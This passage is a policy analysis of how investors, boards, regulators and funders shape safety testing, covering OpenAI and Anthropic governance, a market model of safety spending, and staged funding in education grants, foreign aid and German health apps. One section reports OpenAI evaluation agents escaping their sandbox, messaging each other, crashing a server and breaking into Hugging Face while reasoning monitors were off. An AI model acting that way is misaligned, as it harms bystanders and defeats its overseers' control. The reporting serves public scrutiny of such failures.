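But before the restructuring, the committee could already delay releases, along with the full board, as The Decoder reported. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, said the agreements largely confirmed existing arrangements, according to a report carried by Fortune (2025). The attorneys general mainly made a safety practice harder to remove. OpenAI must tell California in advance of any material change to the committee's authority, and give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change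 of control. California can hire experts to review such a deal and charge the nonprofit for them. The notice gives the state time to go to court, though not the power to veto.

### What changed at OpenAI afterwards

According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, Kolter later testified that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and that its requests for more information had held up other models. The coalition adds that Kolter described no resistance from the company. This is evidence of restraint, but without dates it does not show that the committee became stricter after October 2025.

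The new arrangements faced a harder test in 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well unreleased models could hack computers. Its AI agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. In May a team noticed that separate agents were exchanging messages, but did not understand why this mattered. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that they did not need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later.

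About 700 agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI did not realise that its models were responsible until a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning were not running on those evaluations. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)).

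California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singled out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

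The reply is relevant to the cause, though it does not excuse a missing monitor. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and neither company had just gone through a restructuring like OpenAI's. No public document shows an investor asking OpenAI to test with less supervision. Pressure to grow may well have contributed, but OpenAI was already under that pressure before its restructuring in October 2025.

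The state that negotiated the safety terms is also suing under general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. Those laws allow a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by the Foundation and one by the company, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it might count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to surrender profits, would matter far more.

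OpenAI showed more restraint with its next model, Astra. In August it said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking ability and would slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed the rating, the first time it had rated a model that high (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). OpenAI slowed development under its Preparedness Framework, a safety policy it first published in 2023, so the rule did not come from the restructuring.

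OpenAI's restraint was also incomplete. The company had not yet specified the safeguards that a model with critical abilities would need, so it had to develop them while Astra's release was on hold. After the release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

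In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. It is weaker than the first because it mostly covers models released to outsiders and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input on its evaluations. The stronger policy remains in force, but Not For Private Gain notes that breaking the weaker one is what exposes the company to penalties under California's AI safety law.

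On 9 September OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page, notes that this was about six weeks before the deadline set by the attorneys general, and that the other nine directors still sit on both boards. OpenAI added a director because of the deadline, and it may have chosen a safety researcher because of the hack.

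In November OpenAI gave four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a secure workspace inside the company to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the rules on publication, conflicts of interest and settling disputes. The arrangement is the largest addition to OpenAI's safety practices since the restructuring, and none of the published investor terms or state agreements called for it. It came after the hack, while California was investigating, so public and legal pressure is the more likely cause.

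### Anthropic's trust and its revised safety policy

Anthropic tried to limit its investors' influence from the start. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of people with no financial stake in the company, can elect a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic without getting a board seat.

Anthropic's trustees lose no money if the company delays a model, whereas the OpenAI Foundation loses money if OpenAI's value falls. But a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The OpenAI Foundation is better protected against such changes because its structure depends partly on an agreement with a state.

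The trust did not stop Anthropic from loosening a central safety promise. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew its safeguards, but Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under it, the company also promises regular public reports on risk.

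Anthropic cited competition as its reason, arguing that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that promising to stop unilaterally made little sense when rivals were racing ahead.

The argument is plausible, since a pause by one company protects the public only if the others are slower or at least as careful. It also suited Anthropic, which had raised $30 billion that month. Nobody has shown that an investor asked for the change. In the same week, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to lift its last two limits on military use, so it was not giving way on everything. The revision suggests that a board shielded from investors still faces market pressure, because a company that falls behind will struggle to raise money for its next model.

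### What other investors and insurers ask for

Most investors seem to do little to check the companies they fund. In 2021 Amnesty International examined 50 of the largest venture capital firms and three start-up accelerators, and found only one whose human rights checks might meet United Nations standards. That study predates the boom in generative AI and covers human rights in general, so it is weak evidence of how firms now judge a model's safety.

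Shareholders in large public companies have shown more interest in companies' use of AI. In 2024 a proposal asking Apple to report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines won about 37 per cent of the vote, and a similar one at Netflix won about 43 per cent. Both proposals failed, and they asked only for a report. Investors may also want such reports to protect the share price rather than the public.

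The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72 per cent of companies in the S&P 500 share index disclosed a material AI risk to investors in 2025, up from 12 per cent in 2023. Disclosing a risk protects a company from later claims that it hid the risk, but does not commit the company to test anything.

Insurers could do more, because they pay when something goes wrong. Some have chosen to avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A company without cover has a reason to be careful, because it bears the full cost of an accident. Lower premiums for companies that pass an independent evaluation would reward the safety practice itself, but insurers need reliable data on accidents to set the discount.

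### When safety is profitable

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the strongest argument that profit can support safety, though the evidence so far might suggest that the two always conflict. In its mathematical model, companies pay for safety purely to make money. One supplier sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency loses customers or pays a penalty.

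The supplier first decides how much safety training to give the model. It then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can add safety training of their own, and finally they compete for customers. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

*a* + *b* / *s*^*β*

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *s* is the total effective safety training, *b* is how much accidents cost when training is minimal, and *β* is how quickly more training reduces them.

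The supplier pays nothing when an accident happens, but it can still profit from preventing one. A safer model saves each firm money, so firms will pay more for it, and the supplier can sell the same improvement to every customer. However, the supplier captures only part of the gain. Suppose safety work would cost the supplier 20 and save each of ten firms 3. The work is worth 30 to the firms together, but a supplier that can collect only half of that would lose 5, so it does not do the work. The firms would gain by splitting the cost, but each negotiates separately.

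Competition between the firms has the opposite effect. A firm that reduces its accident costs can sell more and take customers from its rivals. Much of its gain is a loss to them, so firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to a simple case in which *β* equals 1, products are fairly similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), and firms do at least some safety training themselves.

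| Safety training behind each firm's chatbot (two-firm market outcome = 100) | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| What competing firms choose | 100 | 83 |
| What would maximise the industry's profit | 87 | 54 |

With five firms, competition raises safety training to about one and a half times the level that would suit the industry as a whole. But each firm does less training than it would with one rival, because it sells less and gains less from lower costs, so more competition can reduce safety. If there are enough customers, the supplier eventually finds it worthwhile to do all the training itself, and further customers then raise the total again.

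### Audits, fines and subsidies in the model

Tsoy assumes that regulators can enforce a minimum standard through audits backed by large fines. Such a standard never lowers total safety training, whether it applies to the supplier or to the firms, but it may not raise the total either. If auditors make the supplier do more, firms that were already training the model cut back by the same effective amount, and the total rises only if the supplier's new level exceeds what the firms would have reached anyway. A very strict standard can make the product unprofitable, so firms stop using it or the supplier leaves the market.

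Higher fines for accidents also increase safety spending and reduce profits. Moving existing liability from the firms to the supplier changes only the price, because the supplier adds the expected cost to its fees.

A subsidy for safety training raises both safety and profits, at the taxpayer's expense. In the case shown in the table, paying a fifth of the firms' training costs would raise the total by about 12 per cent. The subsidy should go to the supplier if it does all the training, but to the firms if they already do some, because a modest subsidy to the supplier would then mostly replace the firms' own spending.

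These results depend on the generous assumptions that firms are identical, that the new technology does not drive any of them out of business, and that extra safety training never makes the model less useful. The standard results also include profits and customers' gains from their purchases, but not the injuries accidents cause. Spending more than the industry would like may therefore still be too little for the public.

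In the model, the supplier's customers compete with each other, whereas Anthropic was worried about competition from other suppliers. Tsoy argues that having several suppliers would lower the fees without changing the amount of safety training, provided customers cannot switch easily. That extension leaves out the pressure Anthropic described, which is a race to release the most capable AI model first.

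Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only ordinary errors that become rarer with more training. For those errors, the reply is convincing. A travel agency that pays for its chatbot's mistakes has a commercial reason to want a safer one, and its supplier has a reason to provide it. But Hugging Face was a bystander to OpenAI's tests. Its losses do not automatically make OpenAI's product less valuable to OpenAI's customers, so OpenAI has much less commercial reason to prevent them unless a court or regulator makes it pay.

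## Paying before or after proof in education grants and German health apps

In Tsoy's model, firms know how much a safer chatbot would save them. Schools and patients seldom know how much a teaching method or a health app would help them, so someone has to pay to find out. A funder can insist on evidence before it pays for wide use, or pay for use while the evidence is being gathered. The US Education Department kept the largest grants from its Investing in Innovation Fund (i3) for methods that had already passed a test. Germany's public health insurers pay for some apps for a year or more before the makers have shown that the apps work. Anyone funding an AI tutor or a symptom checker faces the same choice, though neither scheme is mainly about AI.

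### How the education fund worked

i3 came out of the 2009 stimulus law that also subsidised electronic health records. Between 2010 and 2016 the Department awarded 172 grants, worth $1.4 billion in all, to universities, school districts and charities. They were *tiered-evidence grants*, whose size rises with the strength of the evidence already gathered for a project. A team with a promising but untested idea could apply for a Development grant. Validation and Scale-up grants paid for spreading a method that had worked before, across a region or the whole country, and for testing it again. Development grants averaged about $3.4 million and the others about $18 million, so the two upper tiers took almost three-quarters of the money with a third of the grants.

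Every grantee had to fund an independent evaluation, in which neither its staff nor the method's developer collected or analysed the results for students. (The Department's 2026 AI points, by contrast, reward a project for what it contains.) Grantees paid their evaluators, which left some risk of leniency, but other conditions reduced it. Grantees had to make their results public, and the Department spent $25 million on advisers who helped the evaluators plan their studies. All but one evaluator followed the advice to register the plan in advance, which makes it harder to drop an unwelcome result or search the data afterwards for a flattering one.

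The federal What Works Clearinghouse supplied the standards for judging the studies. A well-run randomised trial earns the Clearinghouse's top rating. A trial that lost too many participants can still pass "with reservations". So can a study that compares groups formed without random assignment, if the researchers show the groups were similar at the start.

In the final review, *Federal Efforts Towards Investing in Innovation in Education Through the i3 Fund*, Goodson, McCormick and colleagues (2024) found that 76 per cent of the 148 completed evaluations met these standards, compared with 42 per cent of the other studies the Clearinghouse has reviewed. The gap doesn't prove that the condition worked, since i3 may have attracted teams that were already better at research. More direct evidence comes from 21 Development grantees whose applications proposed evaluations too weak to meet the standards.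 After working with the advisers, 14 of them had designs that could meet them. In those cases the funder changed how carefully an organisation tested its product.

### What the evaluations found

Only 39 of the 148 evaluations, or 26 per cent, found at least one benefit for students and no harm. Success depended heavily on the tier.

| Tier | Earlier evidence required | Grants | Completed evaluations | Found a benefit and no harm |
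|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | None that the method helps students | 115 | 99 | 15 (15%) |
| Validation | Some | 46 | 40 | 19 (48%) |
| Scale-up | The strongest | 11 | 9 | 5 (56%) |

The Social Innovation Research Center found much the same pattern in an earlier count of the 44 evaluations available by January 2017. Half of the projects in the upper tiers had positive results, compared with a fifth of the Development projects.

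The Hechinger Report, an education news site, called the final figures a 74 per cent failure rate, which is a little harsh because 36 of the 148 evaluations did not meet the standards and so could not reliably show whether the method worked. Among the evaluations that met the standards for at least one student outcome, 35 per cent found a benefit and no harm. The most common result was *null*, meaning no statistically significant effect, and only a few methods left students worse off.

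Methods that came with earlier evidence succeeded about three times as often as those without it, but roughly half of the methods that had worked somewhere before did not clearly work again. One good trial of an AI tutor in one district would be a stronger reason to pay for a larger trial than to buy the tutor for every school in the state.

The results for the largest grants are also less certain than they look. In their evaluations, about two-thirds of the Scale-up grantees left out a fairly large number of the schools, teachers or students who received the method, often without explaining why. If the methods worked less well for those left out, the evaluations overstate how well the methods worked.

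A good trial can also end too soon to show whether a gain lasts. Reading Recovery, a tutoring programme for struggling six- and seven-year-olds, costs about $10,000 a child. It won a Scale-up grant, and a randomised trial that began in 2011 found a large gain in reading. A later study found that by fourth grade the tutored children were reading far worse than similar children who had not taken part. Henry May of the University of Delaware, who led both studies, suspects that the first test used simple words the children had memorised. The charity behind the programme disputes the later result because the researchers had data on only a quarter of the original participants. The missing data is a serious weakness, but the case is still a reason not to treat a short-term gain as final proof.

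### The uses and costs of a null result

A null result from a good trial is useful to every school thinking of buying the method, because it can save them money and, more importantly, teaching time. i3 produced dozens of such results, which schools would probably not have funded on their own.

However, a null result can also mean that the trial was too small. Suppose researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If they assign pupils individually, the number they need in each group is about

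*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

where *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 requires about 390 pupils in each group, while an effect of 0.1 requires about 1,570. Trials that assign whole schools need more again, because pupils at the same school tend to resemble one another. Barbara Goodson told The Hechinger Report that too many of the i3 studies were too small, and that the Department learned over time to ask for larger ones.

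Small trials also overstate the effects they detect. A trial with 390 pupils in each group will usually miss an effect of 0.1, and will detect it only when chance has made it look bigger. This may partly explain why so many promising methods did less well at the next tier.

A grantee with a null result kept the money it had already received, but only significant benefits could support an application to the next tier. Of the Development and Validation grantees whose methods helped students, 38 per cent won a larger grant. The larger grants averaged $18 million, so a good result was worth very roughly $7 million in expected funding. This gave grantees a strong reason to want a good result, which is why i3 needed independent evaluators and registered plans. A grantee that sells training to schools may also lose customers after a null result.

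i3's ideal grantee was BARR (Building Assets, Reducing Risks), a system for spotting and helping pupils who are starting to struggle. It won a Development grant, did well enough to win a larger one three years later, succeeded again with different pupils in other parts of the country, and in 2017 received a third grant to expand nationally. More than 300 schools now use it.

The method is slow, though. Most evaluations of the first grants, awarded in 2010, did not appear until 2016, and the Social Innovation Research Center thought six years was too long to wait. The delay would be worse for AI, because the developer would have replaced the tested version several times before the results appeared. The Center also judged that the lowest tier of grants had produced few if any groundbreaking ideas.

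i3's successor, the Education Innovation and Research programme, made its first grants in 2017 and kept the tiers. It encourages teams at the lowest tier to change their method as the data come in. Its largest grants are much smaller than i3's, and help teams to make a method cheaper or easier to copy before anyone pays to spread it nationwide.

### A staged fund for foreign aid

In 2010 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) began a smaller fund on the same principle. Development Innovation Ventures (DIV) took proposals from charities, companies and academics working on any problem in any poor country. Michael Kremer, an economist who later shared a Nobel prize, co-founded it. By USAID's count (2022), DIV had received 11,762 applications and made 252 awards worth $172 million.

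DIV made small awards for pilots, larger ones for rigorous tests and the largest for expansion. In slides from a talk, *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics*, Kremer (2023) described the outcomes of the 43 awards DIV made to 41 projects in its first years.

| Stage | Maximum award | Awards made | Total awarded | Share reaching over a million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | $100,000 | 24 | $2.4 million | 17% |
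| Test | $1 million | 18 | $9.6 million | 25% |
| Expansion | $15 million | 1 | $7.4 million | 100% |

With so few awards, the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. The fourth column is more useful for judging the cost of failure. Pilots received more than half of the awards but only an eighth of the money, so DIV could afford for most of them to fail.

Kremer and colleagues estimated that the early awards produced at least $17 of social benefit for every dollar spent. Nine of the 41 projects had reached more than a million people, and five of those had good data on their effects, according to the Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)*. Those five had produced $281 million in benefits by 2019. The researchers divided that by the $16 million cost of the whole portfolio, counting the other projects'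 benefits as zero.

One of the five provided cheap reading glasses. A trial among tea pickers had found that glasses raised their productivity by 22 per cent. The researchers assumed half that gain for the 6.8 million pairs distributed in 43 countries, and credited DIV with 5 per cent of the benefit because it had supplied 5 per cent of the investment in the innovation. This came to $31.8 million from an award of $430,000. Stickers urging Kenyan minibus passengers to speak up about dangerous driving added $2.6 million. The other three projects (water treatment dispensers, software for community health workers and digital monitoring of staff attendance) therefore account for almost $250 million of the total, and without them the ratio would be about 2 to 1.

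Funds of this kind normally depend on a few projects for their return, which is a good reason to judge the portfolio as a whole. This dependence also makes the estimate sensitive to a few assumptions, most importantly about what would have happened without DIV. Kremer says that the method does not measure this. If another donor would have paid for the water dispensers, DIV deserves less credit for them, whatever share of the investment it supplied. But even if 94 per cent of the benefits credited to DIV would have happened anyway, it would still have broken even. Kremer also disclosed that he was DIV's scientific director and had helped to develop some of the innovations, so an outside check would be valuable.

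DIV's own funding was insecure despite its results. It stopped taking applications in 2017 because it did not know whether it would have any money, and a yearly allocation from Congress then kept it going. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025. DIV's former leaders, including Kremer, now run an independent DIV Fund that raises money from other donors. The fund offers up to $200,000 for a pilot, $500,000 for a test and $1.5 million for expansion, according to its *Test Bright Ideas Scale What Works*. In *Testing bright ideas*, the fund updates its estimated return to $39 per dollar.

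The maximum grant for expansion is a tenth of what it was in DIV's early years, which reduces the reward for passing a test. Staged funding also requires a team to spend years gathering evidence in the hope of a larger grant, and the team has less reason to do so if it doubts the funder will still exist by then.

### How Germany pays for health apps

Germany lets patients use health apps before the apps have been proven to work. Under a 2019 law, doctors can prescribe health apps on an official list, and public insurers must pay for them. Most of the apps treat mental illness, and others cover conditions such as obesity, back pain and tinnitus. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) keeps the list. It has three months to check each application for data protection, technical quality, ease of use and evidence that the app improves patients' health or care.

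A maker without that evidence can ask for a provisional listing. It then receives *provisional payment*, meaning payment while it gathers the evidence for a permanent listing. It has 12 months to do this, and BfArM can extend the period to 24. Apps in a higher medical risk class do not qualify and must prove their benefit first. This is sensible, because patients use provisional apps before anyone knows whether they work.

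The manufacturers' association BVMed points out that makers of provisional apps must already show plausible signs of a benefit, usually from data they have collected. The health ministry, Bundesgesundheitsministerium, says more than 200 makers had applied by December 2024, when the list held 56 apps.

For the first year the maker sets its own price, whether the listing is provisional or permanent. A price negotiated with the insurers applies from the thirteenth month. But the two sides cannot negotiate until the trial is over, so the insurers keep paying the maker's price and claim back the difference later. If the app fails, the negotiated price is normally zero, and the maker must repay everything it received after the first year, but nothing from the first year.

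A hypothetical app costs €550 and gains 1,000 users a year. Over a two-year trial, insurers pay its maker €1.1 million. If the app succeeds and the negotiated price is €230, the maker repays €320,000 and keeps €780,000. If it fails, the maker repays €550,000 and keeps the other €550,000.

### What happened to the first 74 apps

The insurers' national association, the GKV-Spitzenverband, must by law report to parliament on the apps every year. Its latest report (GKV-Spitzenverband, 2026) covers the scheme from its start in 2020 to the end of 2025.

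| Position at the end of 2025 | Apps |
|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 14 |
| Provisional at first, later permanent | 34 |
| Provisional and still on trial | 10 |
| Provisional at first, later removed | 16 |
| Total | 74 |

Of the 50 apps that had finished a trial, 34 won a permanent listing, though one in five of those were listed for a narrower use than their makers had proposed. The makers' association, SVDGV, treats this as a success. In its *DiGA-Report 2025*, Meskendahl and Bachmann (2026) argue that it shows how important the trial year is.

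The apps' success rate of 68 per cent is not comparable with the 15 per cent for i3's Development grants. The apps had passed BfArM's first check, and their makers had some data before they applied. The studies also measured different things, and the apps may have had an easier test to pass.

Extensions became normal. Of the 34 apps that went from provisional to permanent, 30 needed more than 12 months and half needed at least 24. An extension may be reasonable if a study is slow to recruit patients, since a rushed trial would be worth less. But it also keeps the price set by the maker in force for longer.

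Those prices rose from an average of €411 in the scheme's first year to €544 in the latest report. The 40 prices settled by negotiation or arbitration average €227 for 90 days of use, 59 per cent less than the same apps cost before. The most expensive app, levidex for multiple sclerosis, went from €2,077 for an unlimited licence to €248 for 90 days. It had been on trial for 29 months, five more than the law allows.

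### What the insurers paid for

The insurers spent €401 million on the apps by the end of 2025, including €171 million that year. They estimate they paid €56 million more in the apps' first years than they would have at the average negotiated price, and they can't recover it. They overpaid by another €63 million in later months, which the makers should return. The association calls the €119 million total a subsidy for business, and wants negotiated prices to apply from the first day and provisional listings to end. The AOK-Bundesverband's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026), a statement from one of the largest groups of insurers, makes the same two demands.

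These are separate complaints, and the figures support the one about prices much better. The apps that BfArM later removed from the list cost insurers about €7.5 million in their first years on it, which was less than 2 per cent of all spending. Most of the €56 million went on apps that stayed on the list. Negotiating prices from the start would have saved most of that money without ending provisional payment.

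Failed apps may end up costing insurers much more, because some makers can't repay what they owe for later months. By the end of 2025, nine makers had declared insolvency, and insurers were at risk of losing more than €25 million in claims over removed apps. If they recovered none of it, failed apps would cost them about €33 million, or 8 per cent of spending. Several makers reduced this risk in 2025 by cutting their prices after the first year, while their trials were still running.

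The best argument for provisional payment is that a young company needs income to survive a long trial. Without such payment, the makers of some of the 34 apps might never have produced their evidence. Nobody has compared these makers with similar ones who received no money, so the size of the effect is unknown. Provisional payment is not always necessary, since 14 apps already had their evidence when they joined the list.

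Paying per user also gives makers a reason to find as many users as possible before the trial results are known. According to the insurers, some makers advertise "clinically confirmed" effects while the trial is still running. Others work with telemedicine sites, where a patient fills in a short questionnaire and then gets the necessary certificate from an unfamiliar doctor by video. The patient's own doctor, who would know best whether the app was suitable, may not be involved.

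Caps limit what insurers pay for widely used apps before a price is negotiated, but apps whose main function relies on AI are exempt. The exemption may reflect the cost of developing such apps, but it also gives makers a reason to add AI or to describe existing features as AI. The insurers' report gives no example of a maker doing so.

### The quality of the trials

BfArM's president, Karl Broich, writes in the makers' report that every permanent app was tested in a randomised trial. That is a higher standard than most evidence in this field meets, and than many i3 evaluations met. Broich also cites a 2025 review by Sippli and colleagues of 23 published studies on 21 apps. It concluded that the studies varied widely in design, length and what they measured, and that readers should check the reported effects for bias. Broich wants better evidence and longer follow-up.

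When the insurers discussed the evidence in an earlier report, the makers' association asked them to delete the chapter, arguing that the law makes BfArM responsible for judging trials and that the insurers had not examined the studies (SVDGV, 2025). The association is right about BfArM's role, but it did not address whether the trials are biased. The insurers have an interest in finding fault with products they must pay for, and the makers have an interest in defending them, so Sippli and colleagues' review deserves more weight than either side's view.

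Patients in a trial may also differ from those who use the app later, so an app that helped people in its trial could still do nothing for many of its current users. Studies of insurance records suggest that a significant number of users do not have the condition the app is meant for, or have another condition that makes it unsuitable. German prescriptions for apps do not state the diagnosis, so insurers cannot check.

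### Paying by results

In 2024 parliament decided that the apps' results in everyday use should affect their price. At least 20 per cent of each negotiated price must depend on success, according to a joint statement by the GKV-Spitzenverband and the makers' associations. At the average price of €227, that would be about €45. Makers must also report how long and how often patients use the app, how satisfied they are and how healthy they feel. BfArM will publish the results in its list, where patients and doctors could see them. Few other funders require this kind of monitoring after launch.

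The detailed rules took effect on 1 February 2026, but makers do not have to submit their first data until April 2027. The law originally set January 2026 as the start for outcome-linked prices. The Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Digitalverband warnt vor neuen DiGA-Abschlägen* (2026) reported that by October the makers' association was saying these prices would apply only from 2027.

Insurers and app makers rarely agree, but both dislike the plan. They say it will create a lot of paperwork and that they will learn little from it. They have a point about the data, because many people with back pain or depression feel better after three months whatever they do. Without a comparison group, the data can't show how much of the improvement is due to the app. The data could still reveal an app that most people abandon, or one whose users say they are getting worse.

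A newer proposal would use a simpler measure. From January 2027, an app's price would fall by the share of its users who stop within 28 days. If a quarter of users stopped early, a price of €227 would drop to about €170. App makers object that some patients stop because they reach their goal quickly, go into hospital or develop a condition that makes the app unsuitable.

The last objection matters for safety because the proposal would reward makers for keeping patients on an app, whether or not they got better. A patient whom the app does not suit should stop using it, but the maker would lose money by saying so. An exception for patients who stop on medical advice would remove much of the problem. The AOK insurers suggest a compulsory test period of at least 14 days, which seems a better way to avoid paying for apps that people try once and forget.

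### Who pays when a product fails

When an i3 or DIV project failed, taxpayers lost only the grant. Participating students and villagers lost time, and sometimes the chance of something better, but the size of the grant limited how many of them each project could reach. In Germany, insurers bear the cost of failure in the first year. The maker is supposed to bear it afterwards, but if the maker is insolvent, the insurers pay for that too. No fixed budget limits how many patients use an app in the meantime.

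A grant also ends unless the funder decides to renew it, so if the evidence is poor, the funder can do nothing. An app on the German list keeps earning money until BfArM removes it, and its maker can challenge the removal in court. BfArM provisionally listed sinCephalea, an app for preventing migraine, in October 2022, and removed it two years later because it thought the maker had not shown a benefit. A court then ordered BfArM to put the app back while the case continued. The maker entered insolvency proceedings in February 2025, but insurers kept paying €690 a time until a higher court's decision ended the listing in January 2026. The insurers expect to lose most of the €10 million or more that they are owed.

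Even so, the German scheme is much better at stopping payment than Medicare was with computer-read mammograms. Sixteen apps lost their place in the scheme within about five years because nobody had shown that they worked, whereas Medicare's separate fee for computer reading lasted more than 15 years.

None of these funders pays anyone for deciding not to deploy. i3 came closest, because it paid for the test in full whatever the result, and a team could report a failure without returning any money. But it offered no further money to a team that withdrew its product after a failed test, and nothing prevented a team from continuing to sell a product that had failed.

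In Germany, a maker's incentive to stop depends on when it loses confidence in its app. Within the first year it can leave the list and owe nothing, and two apps came off the list that early. If the maker of the hypothetical app gives up after 18 months, it owes the insurers €275,000 at once. If it carries on to 24 months and fails, it owes €550,000, but it might succeed and keep its place on the market. A company that can't pay €275,000 has little to lose by carrying on, because it couldn't pay €550,000 either, and patients will go on using an app that its maker doubts.

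## Foundations that pay for tests of AI tools

The maker of a German health app may depend on sales of the app while its trial runs. A charitable foundation can pay for a trial directly, and it usually has nothing to sell if the product works. In 2026 three large foundations committed $60 million to testing medical AI in poorer countries. Foundations could also pay charities to adopt untested AI, but few American foundations seem to pay for AI at all.

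### Whether foundations push charities into AI

The best figures come from Smith Arrillaga, Grundhoefer and Im (2025), in *AI With Purpose*, a study for the Center for Effective Philanthropy, which advises donors. In April and May 2025 they surveyed 768 American foundations that give away at least $5 million a year, and 215 (28 per cent) replied. One question was about "AI implementation support", meaning any help, financial or not, that a foundation gives its grantees "for the purpose of adopting or implementing AI in their work". About 90 per cent of the 209 foundations that answered it gave no such support, and another 8 per cent gave it to only a few grantees.

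More than a third of the foundations that gave no support said that grantees had made few or no requests for it. In a parallel survey of 451 charities, 83 per cent said that none of their foundation funders had discussed using AI with them. Yet almost two-thirds of the charities already used AI, mainly for communications, office work and fundraising. Most of these evidently started without a foundation paying for AI or discussing it with them.

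Among the tenth of foundations that gave support for AI, about half said it usually came through general operating grants, which a charity can spend as it likes, whether on a chatbot or another helpline worker. Perhaps one foundation in twenty, then, gives money specifically for AI.

However, the survey counts foundations rather than dollars, and a few large donors can matter more than hundreds of small ones. In July 2025, a group including Bill Gates and Charles Koch committed $1 billion to AI tools for economic mobility. From 2018 to 2023, American foundations gave an estimated $300 million in total to AI programmes, a third of it for governance and policy.

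Future of Good's *Funders are receiving more AI proposals* (2025) describes interviews by Project Evident, a non-profit consultancy, with 34 American funders of AI projects and five charities that used AI. The charities reported "enormous pressure to move quickly", though the article does not trace the pressure to any funder's conditions. Some were wary of training schemes run by technology companies, whose grants to users of their own software are partly discounts for new customers. One interviewee said, "They're giving you money, but they're also charging you money".

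Jared Chung, who runs a careers charity built around an AI coach, thinks funders are too cautious. In *Why Funders Freeze on AI*, Chung (2025) suggests that they ask which risks matter most, how the charity would notice a problem and who would act on it. These are good questions for any funder, even if Chung has an interest in the answers. But Chung also prioritises detecting problems over preventing them, which is risky advice for a service where one bad reply can hurt someone.

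At least one fund will pay people to resist AI. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* offers $10 million from ten foundations, in grants of $75,000 to $1 million, for American communities that want a say over the technology. Projects do not have to use AI, and those meant mainly to spread its use do not qualify. For example, a coalition of workers could get a grant to challenge AI surveillance in their workplace. The fund also excludes projects that are primarily research, so it mostly supports campaigning and rule-making to restrain AI, although it accepts projects that develop new ways of auditing AI.

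### Evidence for AI in Health

The Gates Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Wellcome fund Evidence for AI in Health, a $60 million programme that pays for evaluation rather than product development. The money should last three years. The Gates Foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026) cites a review of 86 randomised trials of medical AI between 2018 and 2023, only four of which took place in low- and middle-income countries. A tool that works in Boston may fail in a clinic with different diseases, fewer diagnostic tests and an unreliable internet connection.

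Evidence for AI in Health's *Request for Proposals* (2026) opened the first funding round in February. The round covers software that helps frontline health workers with decisions such as diagnosis and referral, but not chatbots that patients use directly. The tool must already have performed accurately in validation studies. Charities, companies, universities and governments can apply, but the lead organisation must operate in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia, and at least 80 per cent of the money must go to organisations in those regions.

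| | Pathway A | Pathway B |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the tool | Early use | Ready for use at scale |
| Main question | Does it fit into the clinic's work, and is it safe and usable? | Does it improve care and health? |
| Maximum grant | $1 million | $3 million |
| Length | 3–12 months | 12–24 months |

Applicants choose one pathway and their own research method. The funders want evidence on health, safety, workload, cost, staff trust and fairness between groups of patients, and they give priority to studies that cover several of these. They do not set a minimum standard of safety or require every study to measure health, though longer Pathway B studies should do so "where possible". This flexibility suits a varied field, but a team could spend up to $3 million and still not learn whether patients got better.

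The funders also do not require a comparison between AI and better-funded human care. A team can simply compare clinics that have the tool with clinics that don't, but a health ministry also needs to know whether the same money would do more if spent on another nurse or a senior doctor who answers questions by phone. Cost data will help the ministry decide only if someone has measured what the nurse or doctor would achieve.

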